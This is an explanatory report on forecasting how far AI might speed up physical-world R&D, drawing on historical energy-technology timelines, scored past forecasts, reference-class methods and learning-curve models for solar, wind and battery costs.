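# Forecasting how far AI will speed up physical-world R&amp;D, using the record of energy forecasts

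## The claims about AI and hardware, and why energy is a useful comparison

Physical-world R&D is research and development whose progress depends on making, testing and building physical things. Examples include developing a new battery chemistry, a fusion reactor or a cheaper way to coat a solar cell. Proving a theorem doesn't count, because a computer can do and check all the work. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to compress decades of hardware progress into a few years. Others expect it to shorten the desk work but leave the time taken by furnaces, test rigs and building permits roughly unchanged. Energy technology offers a way to test such forecasts, because people have published dated predictions about it for decades, and those predictions can be checked against price records and metered electricity.

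The dispute is over the speed-up, which is the time a step or project would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If AI shortens a test campaign from twelve months to six, the speed-up is 2. The speed-up depends heavily on which step the forecaster measures, so the path of a technology needs to be divided into steps.

### The five stages

A new electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's electrodes, goes through five stages. In discovery and design, researchers pick a candidate and design a cell around it. In testing, they make small cells and charge and discharge them, often for months because they also need to learn how the cells age. In demonstration, a full-size unit runs in real conditions. For a battery, that might be a pack in a test car. For a power technology, it is often a first-of-a-kind plant, the first full-size commercial unit. In manufacturing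 scale-up, production moves from a pilot line to a factory that makes good cells cheaply. In deployment, the finished product spreads through the market.

In *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024), analysts at the International Energy Agency (IEA) judge that finding a new material by computer is less than half of the innovation task. Prototyping, commercialisation, mass manufacturing and market uptake can take years or decades more.

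Much of the confusion in this debate comes from quoting a number for one step as if it described the whole path to market. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out. The IEA gives the example of the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which can process up to 100 times more samples a day than a human-run equivalent. That figure measures throughput. Researchers in the field also report an acceleration factor, which is how many times fewer experiments a method needs than a reference method to reach the same result. A laboratory developing a battery might process a hundred times more samples and need ten times fewer of them, but the battery might still reach the market only a few months earlier if its cells then have to go through a two-year ageing test.

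### A century in a decade

The best-known claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

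Read literally, the range allows a speed-up of 5 times (50 years in 10) to 20 times (100 years in 5). Amodei's reasoning starts from the middle of that range. He argues that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a measurement tool or a technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. More talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. His evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments, and that many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool.

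None of that evidence concerns hardware. The essay mentions energy and manufacturing only briefly, and neither is among its five main subjects. Amodei also says medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions into use, and he cites nuclear power as a technology that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Applying the factor of ten from biology to reactors therefore requires a new argument.

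The essay's list of limits is more useful here than its headline claim. Amodei names five things that hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Hardware and materials science come up under the first, since experiments take a certain amount of time and many have to run in sequence. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over the years (a later section covers how far abundant research labour can do that), but still doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one, because experiments and hardware design take time and people must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic alone.

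MacAskill and Moorhouse make a wider claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that advanced AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They count new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as technological progress. By a century of it, they mean everything one would expect by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the rate of the past century. They expect the acceleration to come from research labour. Total global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, overall research effort will grow much faster.

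MacAskill and Moorhouse list solar power, nuclear power, fracking and national electricity grids among the last century's developments, so their claim covers energy hardware. But they expect less explosive progress where research needs slow or expensive experiments, as in particle physics and drug development, and this exception covers much or all of energy hardware. The drug development example is in tension with Amodei's forecast that AI will compress medical progress into a shorter time.

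A claim this broad is also hard to use because "a century in a decade" describes total progress, which can speed up tenfold while solid-state batteries arrive three years early and fusion hardly any sooner. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) raises the same objection to forecasts of economic output, arguing that we can infer little from tenfold faster GDP growth about when any particular technology will exist.

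### The Genesis Mission after one year

The US government has set a much lower target. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build a shared platform of supercomputers, AI models, scientific data and laboratories. Nuclear fission and fusion are among its priority fields. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no numerical goal for research productivity, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), published the same day, sets a goal to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade".

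Officials have since reworded the goal several times, which affects how it should be scored. On the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website, the doubling applies to "research and innovation". In June 2026 Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the programme, applied it to the country's whole trillion-dollar-a-year R&D effort, including private industry, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). A month later the Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) added that critical discoveries would take months instead of years.

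Gil has also offered larger figures. In February he forecast that research would speed up a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). By April, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil*, he was defining success as 50 to 100 breakthroughs within three to five years, each comparable to AlphaFold, the Google system that predicted 200 million protein structures in two years after laboratories had needed 50 years to catalogue 200,000. The twofold and hundredfold figures can both be right only if they describe different things. Presumably the first describes the national research effort and the second describes single steps of it, since a hundredfold speed-up would finish a ten-year development programme in about five weeks.

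Doubling in a decade means growing a little over 7 percent a year. How much AI would have to speed up research to achieve that depends on how productivity would have changed without it. An OECD review of ways to measure research productivity cites work by Bloom and colleagues (2020) on computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years for half a century, but the research effort needed to sustain this grew nearly twentyfold, or about 6 percent a year. If all American research followed that path, its productivity would fall by almost half over ten years, and a doubling from today's level would be between three and four times the level without AI. Chips are only one field, and another contributor to the same OECD volume disputes that transistor counts are a good measure of progress. Still, the department's statement could mean a speed-up of 2 or of nearly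 4, and the department has not said which.

After a year, the Genesis Mission has a platform and partners but is short of funding. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and the like. The October awards brought the first-year total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of the projects is a "digital twin", a detailed running simulation, of SPARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' fusion demonstration machine.

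Both chambers of Congress turned down a request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. For now, the department is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding is keeping the mission smaller than it should be. He has also had to answer reports that the department is moving money from other research into Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If it were, any gains in the favoured fields would have to be weighed against losses in others.

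These figures count money, partners and projects, and none measures a speed-up. The executive order requires the energy secretary to report to the President each year on outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances", but it does not require anyone to publish the report.

### The IEA's two views

Energy analysts have a standard way to project progress, the learning curve. It relates a technology's unit cost to its cumulative production, the total amount ever made. The experience rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles; many sources, including the IEA, call it the learning rate. The IEA projects a rate of 15 percent for electric-vehicle batteries, so a pack that costs $100 today would cost $85 after one doubling and about $72 after two.

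The IEA reports two views on how AI will affect such rates. Some analysts think AI will keep current projections on track. Even that would be an achievement, since experts question whether batteries can sustain a 15 percent rate for decades, and shortages of key materials have recently pushed prices up. Others see AI as a more disruptive force that could make today's rates "look very conservative".

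The second opinion is easier to test than the first. If it is right, costs will drop faster than the curve. If the first is right, the rate will stay at 15 percent, but the same would happen if AI made no difference and there was no slowdown to offset. Only someone who wrote down beforehand the lower rate they expected without AI can tell those cases apart. The experience rate also measures the drop in cost per doubling, not per year, so AI could, without changing the rate, make batteries cheaper sooner by helping factories grow faster.

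### Writing a claim that can fail

Epoch AI suggests making forecasts of this kind by defining one technology concretely, stating the assumptions about AI, and then estimating how long development would take. To score the forecast afterwards, a forecaster also needs an endpoint, a baseline and a date.

The endpoint needs the most care, because the same phrase can refer to events decades apart. "Fusion works" might mean a laboratory result, a working prototype, a first sale of electricity, a cost per megawatt-hour that competes with gas, or a given share of the market. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has pressed the Department of Energy to attach specific outcomes to the 26 challenges of the Genesis Mission. It cites the nuclear challenge as a good example, with targets of twice the schedule speed and operating costs more than 50 percent lower. These targets are much better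 than "double productivity", but a scorer would still need to know which reactors they cover, what schedule the speed is measured against, and by what year they should be met.

Forecasters usually estimate the baseline, or what would happen without AI, from a reference class, a set of past cases they treat as comparable. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that class. Forecasters can also estimate the baseline from a learning curve. When there is little past data, they can use expert elicitation, a structured survey that asks specialists for probability ranges rather than single guesses. Before using a method based on past data, forecasters can test it with a hindcast, fitting it to early data and scoring it on later data.

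The second IEA opinion, that AI could make today's rates look very conservative, is a good example of a vague claim that can be made precise.

| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Technology | Lithium-ion battery packs for electric cars, worldwide |
| Endpoint | A cost: the average pack price per kilowatt-hour falls at least 25 percent for each doubling of cumulative production, in constant dollars and with lithium, nickel and cobalt held at 2028 prices |
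| Baseline without AI | The 15 percent that the IEA projects |
| Date | Measured from the end of 2028 to the end of 2034 |
| Condition | By the end of 2028, battery makers can buy AI that does any desk-based research task as well as a top specialist; otherwise the question lapses |

The 25 percent threshold is a judgment call. A forecaster who thinks 18 percent would already make today's rate look very conservative can use 18 instead and be scored on that. At 25 percent, the $100 pack would cost about $56 after two doublings, far enough below the $72 expected at 15 percent that ordinary noise in the price data should not change the answer. Using the IEA's figure as the baseline also favours the sceptics, since some experts expect less than 15 percent without AI. A yes would not show that AI was the cause, because a price war among manufacturers could produce the same curve. To credit AI,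 a forecaster would want a second question about something AI should affect more directly, such as the time from a new cell design to its first sale.

### Why energy, and where it may mislead

Energy is a useful comparison because its records are unusually complete. Solar module prices go back to the 1970s, and the IEA and the US Energy Information Administration have published projections for specific years for decades, so a forecaster can compare them with what happened. The outcomes are hard to dispute because meters record how much electricity a power station supplies to the grid. Energy technologies also require the kind of physical work at issue here, such as finding sites, pouring concrete, running production lines and waiting for parts to wear out. They range from small factory-made goods like solar cells to reactors that crews assemble on site over many years. Forecasts for them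 have been both too high and too low, which guards against assuming that hardware always falls short of expectations or always exceeds them.

People did the research behind all of this, though, and their labour was scarce. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this scarcity is about to end, so the record alone cannot refute them. It can still provide a baseline and a measure of how wrong confident people tend to be.

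Energy also has features that do not carry over to other hardware. Government policy affects it strongly. A guaranteed price for solar electricity speeds up construction, which makes costs fall faster, while a licensing freeze can stop new reactors regardless of the state of the engineering. Commodity prices also affect the cost data. When lithium gets more expensive, battery packs can rise in price while the factories are still improving, and a forecaster who looks only at the price will think that learning has stopped.

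The slow replacement of old equipment may be the most misleading part of the energy comparison. Power stations run for decades, and the owner of one that is already paid off compares its fuel and upkeep with the full cost of building something new. A better technology can therefore win every new order and still take a generation to dominate the market. The same delay would not apply to equipment that buyers replace every few years. For example, industrial robots would be a better reference class than power stations for the spread of laboratory robots.

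## How long energy technologies have taken, and how dated predictions fared

The time earlier technologies took to reach the market provides a baseline without AI. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* puts the average at more than 30 years from invention to first sale, and about 20 more to reach the mass market. Its examples include combustion engines, air conditioning, lithium-ion batteries and solar panels. At that pace, a battery chemistry invented in 2026 would go on sale in the late 2050s and become common in the late 2070s.

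An average like this makes a poor forecast on its own. It would be the same if every technology took about 50 years or if half took 20 and half took 80, but a forecaster would give very different odds in those two cases. The average also depends on what counts as invention. The IEA's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario* counts from the first prototype instead, and by that measure solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and LED lights took only 10 to 30 years to reach the market.

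### Start dates, end dates and spread

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, offer more usable figures because they define the start and end of the period they measure and report every case. The period starts in the year someone first tested the product at laboratory scale, such as 1954 for the silicon solar cell. A product enters the market when customers can first buy it or, for a power technology, when the first commercial unit supplies the grid. The period ends at "widespread commercialisation", which they set at 20 percent of the peak number in use or of peak installed capacity. For most technologies they use a single country that adopted early, such as Denmark for wind and Germany for solar.

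The 13 cases took a median of 32 years. The quickest was the flat-screen television at 20 years, and the slowest was the car at 69. The table gives the range in years for each group, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Invention to market | Market to widespread use | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement products (mobile phone, flat-screen television, lithium-ion battery, compact fluorescent bulb, LED light) | 5–13 (10) | 14–27 (15) | 20–32 (27) |
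| New products (car, cathode-ray television, cash card, video recorder) | 7–26 (21) | 8–46 (16.5) | 22–69 (35.5) |
| Power generation (gas turbine plant, nuclear, wind, solar) | 18–37 (24) | 18–21 (19) | 39–55 (43) |
| All 13 | 5–37 (18) | 8–46 (18) | 20–69 (32) |

Consumer goods lower the overall figures, which helps explain why the median time from invention to market is 18 years, far below the IEA's 30. Power generation is the slowest group. Gross and colleagues suggest this is because owners keep power stations for decades and engineers need time to work up to large units.

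Other researchers measure only the formative phase, the early period when engineers try out many designs, firms enter the field, and the first markets and rules take shape. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, estimated its length for 16 technologies, using several indicators for its start and end. One indicator of the end is that the technology has reached 10 percent of its eventual market or eventual maximum unit size. The average length was 22 years, which is consistent with the 32 years above because the formative phase ends sooner. Unit size, growth in unit size and initial cost did not seem to explain the differences in length, but technologies that could directly replace an existing one had shorter phases.

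The small units built in this period seem to matter. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that large units came only after an often prolonged period of experimenting with many smaller ones. The historical durations are probably a weaker guide for a developer who plans to go straight from a prototype to a full-size plant.

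Both of these end points are hard to use in forecasting because nobody knows a technology's peak until long afterwards. Bento and Wilson say for this reason that their measures can't be used to analyse technologies still in progress. A share of a national market is easier to check at the time. In 2020 the IEA measured the time from the first prototype to 1 percent of the market in whichever country moves first. Historically this took 20 to 70 years, according to Energize Weekly (2020). The IEA's projections for technologies that were then immature, such as long-haul electric trucks and carbon capture, ran from 18 years to more than 100, according to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020).

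### How people's predictions turned out

Durations alone don't show whether anyone predicted them. A few researchers have tested that by collecting old, dated predictions and scoring them against what happened.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, and 3 "not yet". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 percent of the forecasts were accurate by this measure. The share was about 80 percent in computing and communications and below about 50 percent in every other field.

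Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) takes this as their expected hit rate, partly because they put 25 "less likely" ideas in a separate list at roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. On that reading, they were far too confident. Elsewhere in the book, they suspected that fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, would be widely built in the 1980s and 1990s, but they were not.

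Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looks at the same forecasts by field. Someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on a project that the Tauri Group, an analysis firm, ran for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project's analysts eventually extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055 against later evidence.

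Fye and colleagues also used a stricter rule, under which a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a prediction made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39 percent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14 percent succeeded at 11 years or more, even though the rule allows more years of error at longer horizons.

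Events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, though this presumably covers only events that did happen. Fye and colleagues also found that methods based on numerical trends did best on timing, while expert judgement did best at picking events that would eventually happen. A forecaster can therefore ask specialists whether a battery chemistry will work and use past data to estimate when.

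*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable result. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 predictions for 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. A prediction counted as true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its qualification tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. The 43 predictions about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65, and the 38 about sensing, command and cyber operations averaged 0.87.

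Different scoring rules explain much of the gap between 14 percent and 76 percent. Kott and Perconti asked whether something existed by a deadline, while Fye and colleagues asked whether it arrived close to a particular year. Kott and Perconti also counted a technology as having arrived at roughly the end of the demonstration stage. The score of 0.65 they gave to forecasts of physical technologies is therefore encouraging evidence that people can foresee which hardware will work, but it is little evidence that they can foresee how factories or markets will develop.

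The scoring rules also affect whether technologies appear to arrive earlier or later than predicted. An invention on Kahn and Wiener's list counted as a success even if it arrived as early as 1975, so the list could be wrong only about inventions that came late or never. The military predictions were scored the same way, and Kott and Perconti add that they didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, which would be errors in the other direction. Because this scoring made it nearly impossible to find anything else, a reader who saw only these two studies could easily conclude that technology always falls short of predictions. Fye and colleagues used a rule that could detect early arrivals, and they found many.

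These studies don't give a precise error rate for hardware forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found all of them hard to learn from. Old forecasts are often vague (one from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988), and few include a confidence level. Usually there is also no simple method to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether a 45 percent hit rate reflects poor judgement or hard questions. A more robust finding, shared by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, is that computing or information technology was easier to predict than other fields. Albright attributes this to the long, steady trends in cost and capability that computing already had by 1967. If so, energy hardware with such a trend may be more predictable than energy hardware without one.

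### Errors in building a reference class

The most serious error is to count only technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, partly because good data exist for the successes. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their figure of 32 years applies only to technologies that succeed. Suppose ten technologies leave the laboratory, five reach widespread use after a median of 32 years, and five never do. The chance that a new one will be in widespread use by year 32 is then 25 percent, although the median among the successes suggests 50.

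A list that includes technologies still struggling looks quite different. Just 3 percent of the technologies in the IEA's clean energy guide moved up two steps in maturity in five years. Technologies can also stall for non-technical reasons that faster research would not fix. The IEA thinks many promising ones may fail because demand is too low, according to oEnergetice's *Energy innovations face a challenge in gaining market traction*.

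Unfinished cases cause a milder version of the same problem. Gross and colleagues list LED lights at 24 years, but note that LEDs made up only 0.6 percent of bulbs in British homes in 2016, well short of the 20 percent mark. Leaving out LEDs raises the median from 32 years for all thirteen cases to about 36 for the other twelve.

Growing markets also distort the figures, because the current number in use has to stand in for a peak that hasn't come yet. This makes the 20 percent mark too easy to reach, which may partly explain why newer products in the sample look quicker than older ones. One remedy is a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a phase will end in a given year if it hasn't already ended, and can therefore use data from technologies still in that phase. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Diaz Anadon, 2018) applies such models to formative phases.

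The choice of start date gives a forecaster the most room to distort a comparison, intentionally or not. Gross and colleagues count 40 years for wind power, from 1957 to 1997 in Denmark. But the IEA dates the first wind turbine to the 1880s, which would make it about 110 years to the same end point. Solar took 55 years from the silicon cell of 1954, or about 130 from the discovery of the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the 1870s. Someone who measured wind from its earliest start date and a newer technology from a later stage could report a nearly threefold speed-up even if development had not become any faster.

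The same problem affects a dispute about whether energy transitions are slow. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* summarises ten transitions, collected by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, that took between 1 and 16 years, including France's switch to nuclear electricity in roughly a decade. Gross and colleagues get 39 years for French nuclear power because they start in 1941. Both figures are defensible, since Sovacool measured how quickly a country took up a technology that already worked, while Gross and colleagues measured the whole path from the laboratory.

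Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied to Sovacool that his fast cases were generally substitutes for something older, technologies already proven in other markets, or products with obvious benefits for the buyer. These cases are therefore a good reference class for heat pumps but not for fusion reactors.

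Their reply also shows why replacements and wholly new products should be averaged separately. In Gross and colleagues' sample, replacement products took a median of 27 years and new ones 35.5. The difference is based on nine cases, and one new product, cash cards, took only 22 years. But Bento and Wilson found the same pattern in their own sample. A plausible reason is that a better battery can go into a car that people already know how to sell and charge, while a hydrogen car needs filling stations first.

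Replacing an older technology isn't enough by itself to make a new one fast, though. A new kind of power station also replaces an old one and supplies the same product, yet power generation was the slowest group.

### Choosing the class and stating a range

A forecaster can start from a milestone that the new technology has already passed, such as a first laboratory cell or pilot plant, and collect every technology that passed the same milestone, including those that later failed. The forecaster then keeps the ones that resemble the new technology in the ways that seem to affect speed: whether it needs new infrastructure, whether households or utilities buy it, and whether it is built in a factory or on site. The time each one took should be measured to the same end point, one that an observer could have recognised at the time.

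This usually leaves only a handful of cases, which is too few for a reliable mean but enough for a range. Suppose the new technology is no different in kind from *n* earlier ones. Their durations, in order, divide the timeline into *n* + 1 gaps, including one before the shortest and one after the longest. Without other evidence, the new duration is equally likely to fall in any gap, so it has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being shorter than all the earlier ones and the same chance of being longer than all of them.

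Gross and colleagues have four power technologies, which took between 39 and 55 years. A fifth would have a 20 percent chance of being faster than all four, a 60 percent chance of landing inside the range, and a 20 percent chance of being slower, provided that it succeeds. If the forecaster thinks it has an even chance of succeeding at all, each of those figures halves. For a new kind of power plant that first worked in a laboratory in 2026, the forecast would be:

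| Widespread use in the leading country | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2065 | 10% |
| 2065 to 2081 | 30% |
| After 2081 | 10% |
| Never | 50% |

The 50% chance of success is only an illustration, and a forecaster should replace it with a base rate from a list that includes failures. Someone who thinks AI makes the old durations irrelevant (discussed in a later section) can still use the table by stating how much probability should move into the first row and why.

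The forecast also needs updating as time passes. If a power technology has gone 45 years without reaching widespread use, its reference class should no longer include nuclear and wind, which had both reached it by then. That leaves only gas turbines, at 46 years, and solar, at 55. But the longer a technology goes without reaching widespread use, the more likely it is to be one of the failures that a list of successes leaves out, so these two cases don't show that it will arrive within the next decade. This is a particular worry for fusion, which has a long record of missed dates.

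## Projecting future cost with learning curves

For some technologies, past costs are a better guide than the number of years their predecessors took. Solar modules, wind turbines and batteries have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, so a forecaster can extend the trend and estimate the likely error. The forecaster can assume that cost falls either with the amount produced or with time. These two methods have given nearly the same forecasts in the past, but they would give very different ones if AI made factories grow faster.

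### Wright's law and the time-based law

The learning curve, which the first section described in words, has a simple formula. Many researchers call it Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production:

C = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

Here *X* is cumulative production, *C* is the cost of a unit at that point, *C*₀ and *X*₀ are the values on the starting date, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of *X* multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the experience rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If *b* is 0.32, the rate is 20 percent, and five doublings bring a $100 product down to $33. Doublings come quickly at first, since the second reactor of a new design doubles cumulative production, but an industry that has built a thousand reactors must build another thousand to double it.

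Engineers also use the formula for technologies nobody has sold yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets, lasers and other parts of a fusion plant that factories could make in series. The weak point of such projections is the value of *b*. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on machines that split water to make hydrogen, warns that the experience rate of a very new technology is either impossible to measure or very uncertain.

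Future cost also depends on whether building one variant of a technology makes the others cheaper. Suppose an industry has built 1 gigawatt in total, goes on to 16, and cuts cost by 20 percent with each doubling. If it keeps to one design, it gets four doublings and cost falls by 59 percent. If it splits the new output equally between two designs that don't benefit from each other's production, each reaches only 8.5 gigawatts, including the original gigawatt, and cost falls by 50 percent. AI that found many workable designs at once could therefore slow learning unless manufacturers settled on one.

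Under the time-based law, cost depends only on the date:

C = C₀ × e^(μt)

Here *t* is the number of years elapsed and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. Researchers often call this a generalised Moore's law, after the forecast about transistors by Gordon Moore of Intel. For solar modules since 1980, *μ* has been about −0.10, or roughly 10 percent a year, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

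The two laws are almost impossible to tell apart when cumulative production grows at a constant rate *r*. In that case X = X₀ × e^(rt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives C = C₀ × e^(−brt), which is the time-based law with *μ* = −*br*. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated *b* for solar modules at 0.38, an experience rate of 23 percent, and *r* at 0.318. Multiplying them gives a decline of 0.121 a year, the same as the decline they measured directly.

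Cumulative production tends to grow steadily even when annual production doesn't, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, growth in the annual output of magnesium fluctuated three times as much as growth in the cumulative total.

The two laws give different cost forecasts when growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. The median forecast for the cost of solar in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs keep falling with time even as growth slows, and $12 to $15 if they fall with cumulative production. Baumgärtner and Farmer regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

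AI could make the two laws' forecasts diverge by making production grow faster than it ever has. Costs would then fall faster under Wright's law, but not under the time-based law unless AI also changed the trend over time.

### How quickly a forecast loses accuracy

A trend line gives a single number, but a forecaster needs a range. Farmer and Lafond derived one by treating the time-based law as a random walk with drift:

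y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, *μ* is the drift, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each year cost changes by a typical percentage, which the shock raises or lowers, and the next year's change starts from the resulting cost. A more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treats departures from it as temporary. If a silicon shortage raised solar prices, the straight line would project a return to the old path, while the random walk would project from the new price.

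To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past *m* years and extend it *τ* years from the latest cost. The variance of the error, which is the average squared miss in logarithms, is then approximately:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The *τ* term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The *τ²/m* term comes from misjudging the drift, which matters more the further ahead one looks. Six years of data give five yearly changes, so in a 20-year forecast the shocks contribute 20 and the misjudged drift contributes 80. With 33 yearly changes, the misjudged drift contributes only 12. Many technologies that people expect AI to transform have short records, so most of the uncertainty about them would come from not knowing the trend.

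Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, beer and many industrial chemicals. For every possible year, they fitted the model to the previous six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool the results.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled out less than independent shocks would. The model fit the data once it allowed for this correlation. At longer horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though for horizons up to 11 years this bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

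The choice of technologies favours the method. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made this choice using the full records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The hindcasts therefore show that trends persist among technologies that turned out to improve. About a fifth of the forecasts are for American milk production, which has the longest record, but the results hardly changed when every technology got equal weight.

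For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes. With those values, and with the correlation between shocks included, a module that costs $1 today would have the following forecast:

| Years ahead | Median cost | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.61 | $0.24 to $1.53 |
| 10 | $0.37 | $0.09 to $1.53 |
| 20 | $0.14 | $0.01 to $1.30 |

Even 20 years out, the forecast range for a technology with an unusually good record includes a price higher than today's. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Technologies that improved faster also had more volatile costs, so a forecaster who expects AI to speed up a trend should probably widen the range too.

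The same method gives the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a competitor costs a third as much as solar and its cost never changes. Solar would have about a 10 percent chance of being cheaper after 5 years, an even chance after 11, and about a 72 percent chance after 17. The method suits endpoints such as "cheaper than gas" because it gives a probability for each year, whereas a single trend line gives only one date.

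### Forecasts that depend on production

Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law. In their model, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost equals −*b* times the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock. They ran hindcasts on 51 technologies using the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time-based law, as one would expect if production had grown steadily in most cases.

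Their error formula is more useful for the question of AI. If production grew steadily in the past and will grow steadily in future, but at a different rate, the variance is:

σ² × (τ + (τ²/m) × (future growth rate / past growth rate)²)

Here *σ* is the volatility that remains after allowing for production. Suppose a technology has 40 yearly changes on record and a forecaster looks ten years ahead. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the bracket is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If AI doubles the growth rate, the bracket is 10 + 10 = 20, and the standard deviation of the forecast rises by about a quarter. A production boom would take the technology further from the conditions in which *b* was measured, so a small error in *b* would matter more. The formula also assumes that *b* stays the same during the boom.

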